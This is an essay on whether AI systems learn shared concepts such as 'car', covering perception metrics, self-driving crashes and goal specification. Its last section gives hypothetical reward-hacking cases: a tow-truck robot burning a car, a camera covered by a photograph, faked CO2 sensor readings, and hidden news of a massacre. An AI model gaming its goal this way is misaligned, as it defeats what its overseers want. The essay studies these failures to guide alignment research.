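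Suppose a van parked ahead pulls out 30% of the time when a robotaxi waits behind it. A researcher asks the robotaxi to choose between two goals: that the van pulls out at most *k* times in 100 attempts, or that it pulls out more than *k* times. A competent agent chooses "more than *k*" when *k* is 5 and "at most *k*" when *k* is 80. Its choice changes when *k* is close to 30, so the researcher can estimate the probability from where the change occurs. The error in this estimate shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the length of the goals. The method doesn't work on an agent that can pursue only immediate outcomes, because such an agent can succeed without knowing the probabilities.

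The researchers also tested an agent that broke their assumption. In a random environment with 20 states and five actions, it failed completely on some goals but performed fairly well on average. They still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the goals got longer, at about the rate the theorem predicts.

General agents perform better on some tasks than others, so a single value of δ gives only loose guarantees. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) derives separate guarantees for each transition between states. A robotaxi that handles moving traffic well but towed vehicles badly would then have a reliable model of moving traffic, though perhaps not of towed vehicles.

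These results are good evidence that success across many goals requires knowledge of how the world works, but much weaker evidence that agents will share a category. The theorem assumes a list of states that the agent and the researcher both have, and shows how to recover the probabilities that connect them. If the list has separate states for "van ahead" and "sedan ahead", every competent agent will know how each behaves. The proof doesn't require agents to group the two together or keep them apart under a word like "car".

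### Do trained networks agree about what is similar?

The best-known claim that real networks converge comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024). The paper argues that networks with different designs, training data and objectives are coming to represent things in more similar ways, and are moving towards a shared statistical model of reality. One reason it proposes is the argument that opened this section, that fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few.

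The usual measure, mutual nearest neighbours, depends on which items each system represents as similar, as does Mehta and Bonner's comparison of networks with brains. Suppose a researcher gives 1,000 photographs to a vision network and their captions to a language model. For a photograph of a taxi, the researcher lists the ten photographs that the vision network represents most similarly, then the ten captions that the language model represents most similarly to the taxi's caption. If three of the listed photographs have their captions on the second list, the score for the taxi is 0.3. The overall score is the average over all the photographs, and two unrelated networks would score about 0.01.

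Huh and colleagues found that larger and better language models agreed more with vision models, even though the language models were trained without images. The highest agreement score was about 0.16, which is far above chance but means that more than eight in ten of the neighbours differed. The researchers left open whether the remaining difference was noise or real disagreement.

Later work has mostly questioned what the agreement means. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) considers the evidence for convergence overwhelming but says there is no consensus on what the representations converge to. It adds that different similarity measures give inconsistent results, and asks how much a network's depth, width and type of input bias those results.

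*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights. It used centred kernel alignment, which measures how closely two networks agree about which inputs are similar and equals 1 when they match. Trained models scored 0.612, but models with random weights scored 0.864. Networks of similar design therefore agree a great deal before they have learned anything, presumably because each passes on much of the structure of its input. The trained models also agreed most on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. The paper concludes that language models share a way of representing their inputs, because their designs and training text are similar, but not a way of turning those inputs into decisions.

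The comparison with random networks shows that a high score by itself is poor evidence of a shared model of the world. Trained networks may still have learned something in common. Two untrained networks may both represent a white van as similar to a white wall, while two trained ones may both represent it as similar to a blue van. The agreement between the trained networks is more interesting, even if their score is lower.

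*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that the hypothesis has no criterion for what a representation is about, so it risks mistaking a chance correlation for a representation of something real. The paper connects this with the disjunction problem, in which a detector's output seems to mean "car or convincing picture of one". It cites a technical re-examination by Gröger and colleagues, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), as a sign that the problem has practical consequences, since some of the apparent agreement may come from the growing number of correlations possible by chance. It suggests that a stronger version of the hypothesis would have to examine what a system uses its representations for. If so, the best defence of convergence would define what a representation is about partly by the task it serves.

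Another test, called model stitching, is to join the early layers of one network to the later layers of another and see whether the combination still works. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes stitching as a rigorous test of whether representations are interchangeable. It also notes that researchers have studied convergence mainly in vision and language, and hardly at all in models that predict the results of actions. A braking system or a traffic predictor would need that kind of model.

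### What two views of a vehicle have in common

John Wentworth and David Lorell approach convergence from probability theory. In *Natural Latents* (2025), they ask when two agents that make the same predictions must also have matching concepts, even if each explains the world with its own latent variables. Their answer uses two conditions. Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be two things that both agents can observe. In the simplest, exact version, a latent variable Λ is natural if it satisfies both of these:

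1. Mediation: once Λ is known, *X*₁ provides no further information about *X*₂. In symbols, *P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) × *P*(*X*₂ | Λ).
2. Redundancy: Λ can be worked out from *X*₁ alone, and also from *X*₂ alone.

Suppose a car park has three models of vehicle: a hatchback, a people carrier and a van. A camera on the left of the entrance records *X*₁ and one on the right records *X*₂. Each captures the vehicle's shape and the scratches on the side facing it, and the scratches on the two sides are unrelated. The vehicle's model is then a natural latent, because either picture is enough to identify it and, once it is known, the left picture doesn't help predict the right one.

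Other variables fail one of the conditions. "The model and the scratches on the left" mediates between the cameras, but the right camera doesn't show the scratches. "Whether it is a van" is visible to both cameras but doesn't mediate between them, because if we know only that a vehicle isn't a van, seeing a hatchback from the left still helps us predict that the right camera will show one.

The theorem is that any two natural latents for the same observations determine each other. To prove the exact case, suppose one agent uses Λ and another uses Λ′. By redundancy, Λ′ can be calculated from *X*₁ alone or from *X*₂ alone, and the two results always agree. By mediation, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent once Λ is known, so the two results are independent too. But two results that are always equal can be independent only if they never vary. Once Λ is known, then, Λ′ has only one possible value,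 so Λ determines Λ′. The same argument works in the other direction.

If one agent has a variable with values "hatchback", "people carrier" and "van", and the other has a natural latent with values 1, 2 and 3, there must be a dictionary that translates between them. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that such a translation is guaranteed only if the conditions hold. They expect many systems to use natural latents in practice. A system with limited capacity that has to predict some observations from others will tend to keep only what mediates between them, and a system that can't rely on any single input will tend to track what several inputs have in common.

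This is a precise form of the claim that our concepts come from the world, but the example has three kinds of vehicle, and the label "car" divides them into only two groups. The two agents could translate each other's latents perfectly and agree that the hatchback is a car and the van is not, yet still disagree about the people carrier.

The result also depends on which observations the agents want to relate. If the right-hand camera is replaced with a record of what each vehicle carries, and vans always carry goods while hatchbacks and people carriers carry passengers in the same way, the natural latent is whether the vehicle is a van, which groups people carriers with hatchbacks. If the record instead shows whether the vehicle fits a small bay, the natural latent groups people carriers with vans. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents who want to communicate must still work out which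 words refer to natural latents over which parts of the world. An agent interested in many parts at once would again need all the distinctions. The scores that compare trained networks can't be used to tell whether real systems find such latents, because shared neighbours establish neither mediation nor redundancy.

The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* suggests that convergence is more likely for some concepts than for others. According to the essay, an advanced AI system that has learned to recognize everyday things such as dogs and tables will probably keep using much the same features as people do, because there may be no better way to predict what we call a dog. Concepts of basic physics are more likely to become alien, since our own have changed so much. Convergence is also doubtful for concepts that people invent for a purpose, such as "pawn", which nobody would think of without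 the game of chess.

"Car" seems to be partly like "dog", a category that can be learned by observation, and partly like "pawn", which is defined by the rules of a game. A system could learn that sedans form a kind from how traffic looks and behaves. It would be unlikely to learn "customer's car" or "light truck for fuel-economy purposes" without knowing about the business or the regulation.

### One representation, two boundaries

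Engineers can build two driving detectors on the same frozen backbone, such as DINOv2, and train the last layer of one on Argoverse's labels and the last layer of the other on nuScenes labels. The two datasets classify some pickups differently, so the detectors will too, even though their backbones are identical. Since identical representations don't determine where a detector draws the boundary of "car", partial similarity between different networks can't determine it either.

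A defender of convergence can reply that this standard is too high, because a shared representation can make some boundaries far better than others without settling every case. Dalla Riva's formula supports this reply. Suppose bicycles also enter the car park and make up 40% of the detector's inputs, with hatchbacks at 36% and people carriers and vans at 12% each. Tasks that separate bicycles from motor vehicles, such as checking number plates, have 80% of the weight. The questions about the commercial rate and the small bays share the remaining 20%. Bicycles fit in a small bay and aren't charged the commercial rate.

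With two labels, the best choice is now to separate bicycles from everything else. No matter how the last 20% is split between the two questions, this division has a loss below 0.03, while every other division has a loss above 0.09. Operators who disagreed about people carriers would therefore all choose the same boundary. A category of bicycles and vans would be worth having only for a very unusual set of tasks.

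This explains why so many annotation rules treat sedans the same way even though nobody coordinated them. It also limits what we could conclude from agreement between general systems. Such systems could share the boundary between cars and bicycles because nearly every task requires it, and share a detailed description of pickups, people carriers and vans because some task requires each distinction. But if it makes no difference to most of their tasks whether a pickup counts as a car, a single task or the habits of whoever wrote the labels can decide it.

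## What happens when a category is reused for another task?

In a self-driving car, the program that uses the detector's categories most is usually the planner, which chooses the car's path and speed. The planner has to account for where other road users will be in a few seconds, and a driving system can predict this partly from the labels the detector gives them. A label that was first used to tell cars from bicycles is then also used to predict how they will move. Official documents describe two cases in which a collision followed a wrong prediction.

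### The pedestrian in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk, in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but it never classified her as a pedestrian.

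Uber's software predicted an object's path from its goal and its tracking history. The goal depended on the object's category. For a vehicle in a lane, for example, the software normally predicted that it would continue along that lane. The tracking history was the positions where the system had already seen the object. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using this history. Objects classified as "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary.

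| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted motion |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
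| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

Until 1.5 seconds before impact, none of these predictions put her in the car's path. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³. A car needs about 42 metres to stop from 45 miles per hour within these limits, so the system had to predict the collision a little over two seconds ahead. It did so only 1.2 seconds ahead, too late to stop within these limits. The software then held back braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it was worried about false alarms, and the car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

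The software misclassified the pedestrian, but classifying her correctly might not have been enough. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the design did not consider jaywalking pedestrians. The software also assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, although it could predict a crossing from her speed if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian. The clearer fault was that it treated her earlier positions as irrelevant once her label changed. Her position a second earlier was just as informative whether the software called her a bicycle or an unknown object.

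Other failures were unrelated to categories. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down until about a second before the crash. Volvo's own emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The NTSB found that Uber's inadequate safety culture had contributed to the operator's distraction.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed. In the company's simulation of the crash, a new version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. That version included other changes too, so the simulation doesn't show how much keeping the history would have helped on its own.

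### The pickup in Phoenix

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle. The tow truck was driving along the center turn lane, and the pickup stuck out into the lane to its right. A Waymo car came up behind in that lane and hit the pickup. The tow truck didn't stop, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither Waymo car was carrying passengers, and nobody was hurt.

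Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, covers 444 vehicles. It states that the software may have mispredicted the motion of a towed vehicle that stays at an angle to the tow truck and doesn't follow directly behind it. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) also attributes the wrong prediction to the mismatch in orientation between the two vehicles. Neither document reports how the software classified the towed pickup, and the filing doesn't give the cause of the defect.

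The documented fault is therefore in the prediction, and the category may have been correct. The filing limits the defect to vehicles towed at a persistent angle, which suggests that the software coped with ordinary towing. If so, the software may already have had something like a "towed" category, and failed because it expected towed vehicles to follow the truck. The filing doesn't support comparing the pickup with the towed sedan in the six-object table and concluding that the software expected the pickup to drive off under its own power.

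A newer Waymo recall involves school buses, which a planner must treat differently when their red lights are flashing. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo cars that were stopped or stopping for a school bus sometimes moved off again while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The cars had already responded to the bus, so they probably hadn't failed to detect it. They may have misread the signal or followed a wrong rule about when to proceed. The category "bus" is correct whether the lights are on or off, so the planner can't use it alone to decide whether to wait.

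### Two misses with the same score

Ordinary detection scores would not reveal these faults. A detector that draws an accurate box around a towed pickup and labels it "vehicle" gets a full score, regardless of where the planner expects the pickup to go. Benchmarks also usually score each frame separately, so a detector that labels an object correctly in half the frames gets the same credit whether those frames are consecutive or alternate with mislabeled ones. But Uber's system discarded an object's history each time its label changed.

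Even simple misses that lower a score equally can have very different consequences. Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 10 m/s on a street with ten other cars. Detector A finds all of them except a parked car 50 metres behind. Detector B finds all of them except a stationary car 10 metres ahead in the same lane. Both find nine cars out of ten with no false alarms, so both have an average precision of 0.9.

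With detector A, the planner does what it would have done with a complete list. With detector B, it drives on and reaches the stationary car in about a second. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, express such differences as the braking needed to avoid a collision. For a stationary object at distance *R*, a car with speed *v* and reaction time *t* needs a deceleration of

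*v*² / (2 × (*R* − *vt*)).

With their reaction time of 0.3 seconds, avoiding the car ahead requires braking at 100 / (2 × 7), or about 7.1 m/s², which they would class as emergency braking. The parked car behind requires no braking.

### Grading a detector by the plan

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed grading detectors by how much their mistakes change a plan. They trained a neural network planner on about 1.2 million car trajectories from the nuScenes recordings. The planner takes a map and the positions of nearby objects over the past two seconds, and outputs probabilities for where the car will be at each moment of roughly the next four seconds.

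To grade a detector, they run the planner once with the annotators' objects and once with the detector's. They then compare the two sets of probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives the metric its name, planning KL-divergence or PKL. For each future moment, it adds up

*p* × log(*p* / *q*)

over all possible positions, where *p* is a position's probability with the true objects and *q* is its probability with the detected ones. The result is zero if the detector makes no mistakes.

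Suppose the planner can only stop or drive on. Given the true objects, it assigns these outcomes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If missing the car ahead changes the probabilities to 0.2 and 0.8, the divergence is about 1.15, using natural logarithms. If missing the parked car behind changes them only to 0.89 and 0.11, the divergence is about 0.0005.

Real scenes produced the same pattern. Philion and colleagues removed five vehicles from each scene. The nuScenes detection score, which combines average precision with errors in position, size and other properties, stayed roughly the same whichever five they removed. PKL became worse when the missing vehicles were close or fast, although nobody had programmed distance or speed into it. For one leading detector, the worst scene contained a phantom vehicle that made the truck ahead appear to move backwards, so the planner predicted that the car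 would stop. In its best scene, the detector reported several pedestrians who weren't there, but they didn't affect the plan because the car was waiting at a traffic light. Philion and colleagues point out that a robotaxi looking for passengers would need to detect people on the pavement accurately, so even two driving systems may need different metrics.

They also asked people recruited online which of two sets of errors was more dangerous, using 75 scenes where PKL and the nuScenes score disagreed. Of 730 responses, 79% agreed with PKL. Some comments suggested that participants hadn't fully understood the task, and people's impressions of danger are weaker evidence than a count of collisions.

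PKL would probably have missed both the Uber and the Waymo fault. Its planner receives objects as filled shapes on an overhead map, without category names, so labeling a bicycle as a car doesn't change the score if the box is right. It would miss the Waymo fault because it measures only the effect of detection errors, not errors in the planner's own inferences. If a planner wrongly predicts that an angled pickup will move out of the way, it makes the same bad plan from the annotators' objects as from a perfect detector's, so the divergence is zero.

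Scores also depend on the planner. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) advises comparing scores only when they come from the same planner. In simulations reported in *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), two planners received the true objects within the cameras' view. One completed 89.7% of the driving events without an at-fault collision, a rule violation, leaving the road or stalling, while the other completed 56.8%. A better detector would not have fixed most of the second planner's failures.

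### Newer measures

Several recent metrics don't need a planner. Kaul and colleagues convert each missed object into the hardest braking it would have required, and each phantom into the speed a car would have lost to unnecessary braking. Between 65% and 93% of the errors they examined on nuScenes and Argoverse 2 fell below their thresholds for a critical error. Their measure can also reverse a ranking based on error counts. On nuScenes, the AB3DMOT system produced fewer phantom cars than CenterPoint (36,239 against 40,172), but its phantoms would have caused about 50% more unnecessary braking in total.

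However, Kaul and colleagues' test for possible collisions ignores lanes. About 90% of the missed cars they rated critical on nuScenes were outside the self-driving car's path, and some were on the opposite side of the road. They therefore recommend using the metrics to find errors worth a closer look, not to certify that a system is safe.

Placing a truck a metre too far away is more dangerous than placing it a metre too near. The metric in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks whether the predicted box covers the object as seen from the car, and whether the box's near side is no farther away than the object's. In an earlier study by the same group, the correlation with the collision rate in simulation, ignoring the sign, was 0.70 for average precision, 0.81 for the nuScenes score, and 0.93 for a version of the nuScenes score that included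 the new checks. These correlations are more direct evidence than people's opinions about danger, though they depend on how realistic the simulation was.

Other measures change which errors count. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) restricts average precision to visible objects that affect the car's plan. *EPSM* (2025) scores object and lane detection together, because errors in one can make errors in the other more dangerous.

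The planner can also guide detection while the car is driving. In *Check Your Blind Spots*, Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) first run a low-compute detector on a low-resolution image. They then insert a hypothetical object at different places and check whether the planner would act differently. The system looks again in high resolution only at the places where an object would change the planner's action, and at the detections on which the current action depends. In 97.5–98.7% of frames across three driving datasets, this led to the same action as processing the whole image in higher resolution, while using 22–27% of the pixels.

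They prove that the two actions always match for certain kinds of planner, provided that the detector finds the same objects in a cropped image as in the whole one and the crops cover every place that matters. Real images meet these conditions only approximately. The method is also designed to match the high-resolution detector's action whether or not that action is good, so it would reproduce a mistake such as taking a pedestrian for a bicycle.

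### Adding "parked" and "towed"

Better metrics can identify harmful mistakes, but they don't give the planner information that its categories leave out. The most direct remedy is to add attributes, such as "parked" or "towed", to the existing categories. According to Fong and colleagues, nuScenes annotators already did this by recording each object's visibility, activity and pose. An object's attributes can change during a recording, even though its class stays the same.

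This division would have suited the Tempe case, because the woman was a person throughout and only her situation changed from moment to moment. Attributes also let several systems share a detector, because each system can ignore the attributes it doesn't need.

Attributes are hard to test because they can combine in so many ways. Three yes-or-no attributes divide one category into eight, and some of the eight may hardly ever occur in the training images. Fong and colleagues describe manual checks that every object had a complete set of attributes consistent with its class. Such checks can't reveal an attribute that nobody thought of, and few people would have listed "towed at a persistent angle". Researchers still use attributes; *DriveMamba* (2026), for example, evaluates an end-to-end driving system partly by its errors in predicting them.

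### Filled or empty space

Occupancy prediction divides the space around the car into small cells and estimates whether each one is filled, without categorizing what fills it. It treats a burnt-out shell, a fallen tree and a delivery van as obstacles, but not a painting of a sedan. This is close to what the braking system in the six-object table needed.

An occupancy system would not necessarily have prevented the collision in Tempe. The system would have marked the cells containing the woman as filled, but for most of the last five seconds those cells were outside the car's lane. Uber's software treated an "other" object in much the same way, as something that occupied a place and would stay there. To brake in time, an occupancy system would also have had to predict which cells would be filled next. Knowing an object's category can help with that prediction, since a pedestrian at the kerb,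 unlike a lamp post, may step into the road.

Engineers can check occupancy against lidar without deciding what counts as a car, but the size of the cells introduces errors. *DriveMamba* criticises an earlier planner test that used cells half a metre wide. The test could report a collision when the car had only come close to an obstacle smaller than a cell. It also built its occupancy map from the obstacles' bounding boxes. A map built from annotators' boxes leaves out anything they didn't mark, so it still depends on the annotation rule even though it has no category names.

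QuAD, a system that Pham Cong and colleagues survey, estimates occupancy only at places relevant to the planner's candidate paths. This saves computation, but those paths then determine what the system perceives.

### Training on the driving itself

In end-to-end training, engineers train the whole system, from camera image to planned path, to drive better. They don't have to decide in advance whether a pickup counts as a car. If angled tow loads need different handling and appear often enough in training, the network can learn this without a label for them.

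Most recent systems still use some categories. Liao and colleagues explain that early end-to-end models produced only a path or control commands, while newer ones such as UniAD and SparseDrive also produce detections and maps, with all the parts trained together. When the researchers changed SparseDrive's training to penalise dangerous errors in its boxes more heavily, its collision rate fell by nearly 30%, so the intermediate detections evidently still affected how well it drove.

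These intermediate outputs also help investigators. The NTSB could reconstruct the Tempe crash because Uber's system had recorded a label and a predicted path at each step. A network that turned images directly into steering would have left a record of what the car did, but no comparable record of labels for the woman.

Engineers then have to rely more on tests of behaviour. *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* (2026) evaluates each driving model in 913 simulated scenes and records events such as collisions and leaving the road. Such tests can catch wrong inferences as well as wrong labels, but only if the scenes include the situations that trigger them. Waymo called encounters like the one in Phoenix exceptionally rare.

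Tests on recorded drives are faster, but they don't show how the car's actions would have changed what happened next. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares published results for eight driving methods on a benchmark of recorded drives and on one where the method controls a simulated car. The methods' overall scores on the two benchmarks had a rank correlation of 0.90, but the correlation was only 0.45 for the part of the recorded-drive score that measures collisions. Methods that drove slowly to stay safe did well on the recordings but lost points in simulation for taking too long.

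## What follows for specifying an AI system's goals?

In the driving systems described so far, learned categories inform the plan, but engineers set its goal of arriving without hitting anything. Engineers can also put a learned category into the goal itself. Suppose a hospital gives a robotic tow truck the goal of keeping cars out of its ambulance bay. The truck recognises cars with the parking network from the earlier example, which doesn't report wrecks, so it would leave a burnt-out shell in the bay. If its planning program searched widely enough, it might also find that burning a parked car achieves the goal just as well as towing it would.

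The example is far-fetched, but it shows why goals put more strain on a category than detection does. A detector meets borderline cases only when they come along, whereas a system that pursues a goal can create them. The general worry rests on an argument in three steps:

1. People care about things in the world, not about sensor readings.
2. So a goal that captures what people want must refer to latent variables in some model of the world.
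3. If a system learned that model for another task, the model may have merged distinctions that the goal needs.

### Goals about things that nobody observes

The hospital wants the bay to be empty, not just to look empty on camera. If engineers rewarded the truck for images of an empty bay, it could earn the reward by hanging a photograph in front of the lens. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) describes the same failure in a system meant to reduce carbon emissions. If its reward depends on a network of CO₂ sensors, the system may earn the most by generating false readings.

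The first step has exceptions. Someone who searches for pictures of cars wants certain pixels on a screen, which are all the search engine can deliver. But most of what people want is not an image on a screen, and some of it they will never observe, such as the happiness of strangers.

John Wentworth, who proved the theorem on natural latents with David Lorell, supports the second step with a simplified model of a person. The person represents the world with variables *X* and chooses the action *a* that maximises

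*E*[*u*(*X*) | do(*a*)],

the expected value of *u* if the person takes that action. The function *u* gives the value of each state of the world. Most of the variables, such as those for cars, are ones that the person can only infer. What the person values is therefore a function of latent variables in the person's own model. To help, an AI system has to work out what those variables correspond to in the world or in its own model. Wentworth calls this the pointers problem.

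The formula contains an expectation because the person can only estimate *u*, but they want the true value to be high, not the estimate. Suppose a system asks someone to rank possible futures from pictures. The person will rank a future with a massacre the same as one without it unless the pictures include news of the killing. The system could then learn to prevent the news rather than the massacre.

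A latent variable in a person's model of the world may also correspond to nothing real, as when somebody values the happiness of ghosts. A system that plans with that person's model will share its mistakes, but a system that plans with a more accurate model may have no variable for what the person values. One reply is that people often have to revise their values after giving up a belief, and a system should learn how they would want to revise them. That seems right, but it gives the system one more thing to learn that nobody can observe.

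The word "must" in the second step is too strong for simple machines. A brake that engages whenever lidar measures something solid within ten metres has no variable for cars. Engineers can rely on it because such readings nearly always come from obstacles and the brake cannot tamper with them. A system that only imitates people also avoids the pointers problem, as Wentworth acknowledges, though it inherits people's shortcomings. But the step is convincing for systems that can find plans nobody has checked.

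### A question about souls

*The Pointer Resolution Problem* imagines an eighteenth-century altruist who asks whether animals have souls in order to decide whether to eat meat. A helpful person could explain at length why "soul" is the wrong concept, or could simply answer the question the altruist was trying to ask, perhaps about animals' moral status. The altruist's concept only roughly matches what the altruist cares about. A commenter objected that modern replacements such as "moral status" may be just as confused.

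The essay argues that an AI system's concepts can be vague in the same way, because systems learn representations only as fine as their learning objective requires. This isn't true of all networks, since networks trained only to estimate distance still learned something about categories. But training doesn't guarantee distinctions finer than the objective rewards. The third step still holds, because it requires only that the model may have merged things the goal depends on keeping separate. Experiments would have to determine how often this happens.

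Connecting a goal to a vague concept can also cause trouble later, even if the system behaves well at first. As the system learns more, the concept can become more precise in several ways that all fit its earlier use. The tow truck might start with one rough concept of a car and later split it into two, cars that run and cars that look intact. Its original goal doesn't determine which of these it should keep out of the bay.

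### Microscopic smiles

In 2001 Bill Hibbard proposed training simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then building the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligent machine would recognise expressions better than people do, so the smiley faces would not fool it.

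Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* (2008) argues that the machine could count microscopic smiley faces as smiles without being fooled. Suppose its training examples are smiles marked as positive, and frowns, cats, a boat and a car marked as negative. A rule that includes microscopic smiley faces and a rule that excludes them both fit every example. The machine will adopt one or the other depending on how it generalises, but the correct choice depends on what Hibbard wanted the rule for. Yudkowsky remarks that somebody classifying artworks might say the Mona Lisa is obviously smiling, even though she is only paint. The picture search in the six-object table accepts a painted sedan for the same reason.

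The essay also retells a story, possibly untrue, about researchers who trained a network to find camouflaged tanks. The network classified 100 new photographs correctly, but the army found it no better than chance. All the photographs of tanks came from cloudy days and all the photographs of empty forest from sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. A better set of photographs would fix that mistake, but the smile detector would be much harder to fix this way, because someone would have to think of microscopic smiley faces before the machine could make them.

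Yudkowsky calls a category unnatural if its boundary depends sensitively on somebody's values. He compares a poison that destroys one kidney with a poison that destroys most of the brain but leaves the body breathing. We call only the second one fatal, because we care much more about brains than kidneys. We can learn from chemistry and medicine what each poison does, but not why we draw the boundary of "fatal" between them.

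This is why he thinks a machine can't first learn such a category from examples and then be told to value it. New technology raises questions that nobody considered when labelling the examples. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece contain no information about whether it is murder to switch off life support for a patient with severe brain damage. The considerations people now bring to that question didn't affect which pictures the Greeks would have labelled "dead".

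### Where "car" differs from "harm"

Many disputes about cars concern facts we can check, such as whether a vehicle runs or how many people it seats. Sedans also form a cluster that is well separated from bicycles. "Harm" has much less of this structure. A surgeon and an attacker may make the same cut, and whether we call it harm depends on why they made it, what would have happened otherwise and whether the person agreed. Agreement is no easier to recognise. Two people may click the same button to accept a contract when only one understood the terms and could have refused.

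Whether a test can settle what belongs in a category depends partly on the role the category plays, not only on the word. People usually decide whether something is a paperclip by checking whether it holds paper together, because they don't value paperclips for their own sake. Yudkowsky points out that this test isn't enough for a machine whose whole purpose is to make paperclips. Someone then has to decide whether a molecule-sized paperclip counts, and no experiment can answer that.

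The hospital wants cars towed only so that ambulances can get in. If engineers gave the tow truck the goal of letting ambulances in, they would no longer have to decide whether a burnt-out shell is a car, because the shell blocks the bay either way. But they may have no deeper goal to use in place of avoiding "harm", since avoiding harm is often the purpose itself.

A category can depend on values without being arbitrary. *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception* distinguishes between valuing a model for how well it predicts particular data and valuing features of the model itself. A fire service that sorts cars by whether they contain a large battery has chosen what to predict, but the facts still determine whether it sorts them correctly. A manufacturer that wants its heavy vehicle to count as a truck because the rules for trucks are looser has a preference about the label. A definition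 of "harm" can go wrong in the same way as the manufacturer's label if the people writing it leave out whatever their own product does. Values about what to predict are easier to teach, because a system can learn the facts and people can then choose which of them matter.

### When features come apart

Specifying a goal would be easiest with concepts that every capable learner acquires. If "car" were such a concept, known as a natural latent, engineers could find it in the system's model and build the goal on it. But even the theorem on natural latents does not determine which kinds of vehicle to group under one word, and there is little reason to expect a learner to draw the boundary of "harm" where we do unless it also learns about our values.

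Other researchers accept that concepts will fail in new situations and try to extend them. Franklin and colleagues use the example of death, which people before the twentieth century could define as the heart stopping. A stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain occurred together, so nobody had to decide which one defined death. Heart transplants separated these signs, and a police robot using the old definition would arrest the surgeons. Franklin and colleagues call this breakdown model splintering. Concept extrapolation is the attempt to carry the concept into the new situation while keeping as much of its meaning as possible.

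In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview, Armstrong places such changes on a continuum, from a repainted car that is obviously still a car to a change in physics so large that it is unclear what an old concept should become. Some concepts have more than one successor. "Temperature" once covered both a physical quantity and how hot a day feels, and we now treat these separately. Armstrong says that no theory guarantees extrapolation will work or shows that it must fail.

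*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea in a simple video game. In every training level, a coin lay at the far right, and the agent's only reward was for collecting it. The agent could have learned to get the coin or just to go right. The researchers then moved the coin to random places and ran each agent on 50,000 new levels. Their own agent used the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE). It looked at images from 50 of the new environments, without receiving rewards there, and produced two candidate goals that both fitted its training.

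| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| random moves to the right | 55.50% |
| standard training | 59.13% |
| ACE, pursuing the average of both goals | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person chose between the goals | 71.70% |

The standard agent did only slightly better than random moves to the right, and it ran past coins. In one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it, while the ACE agent turned back. This difference in behaviour is better evidence than the percentages, because the ACE agent also practised for 100,000 steps in the new environments, which could have improved its score in other ways.

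A system can combine several candidate goals in ways other than averaging. Suppose one plan scores 14 on the first goal and 1 on the second, while another scores 6 on both. The first plan has the higher average, 7.5 to 6. Commenters on *The Pointer Resolution Problem* discussed maximising the lowest score instead, which would select the second plan. But that rule would rank a third plan, scoring 6 and 9, no higher than the second, even though it does better on the second goal and equally well on the first. Adding the logarithms of the scores avoids this and ranks the third plan first. One commenter doubted that any such rule would be practical, because the number of possible interpretations could grow too quickly.

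### Teaching classifiers to disagree

*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) explains how ACE can find rival concepts. Two classifiers learn from the same labelled examples, and training also increases their disagreement about the new, unlabelled images on which they already disagree most. Suppose the first classifier gives a burnt-out shell a 0.6 probability of being a car and the second gives it 0.3, which means a 0.7 probability of not being one. ACE multiplies 0.6 by 0.7 to estimate a 0.42 probability that the first labels the shell "car" and the second labels it "not car". If few images have a higher value, training pushes the first classifier's probability towards 1 and the second's towards 0. For an ordinary sedan with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.97, the value is only about 0.03, so training leaves the classifiers in agreement.

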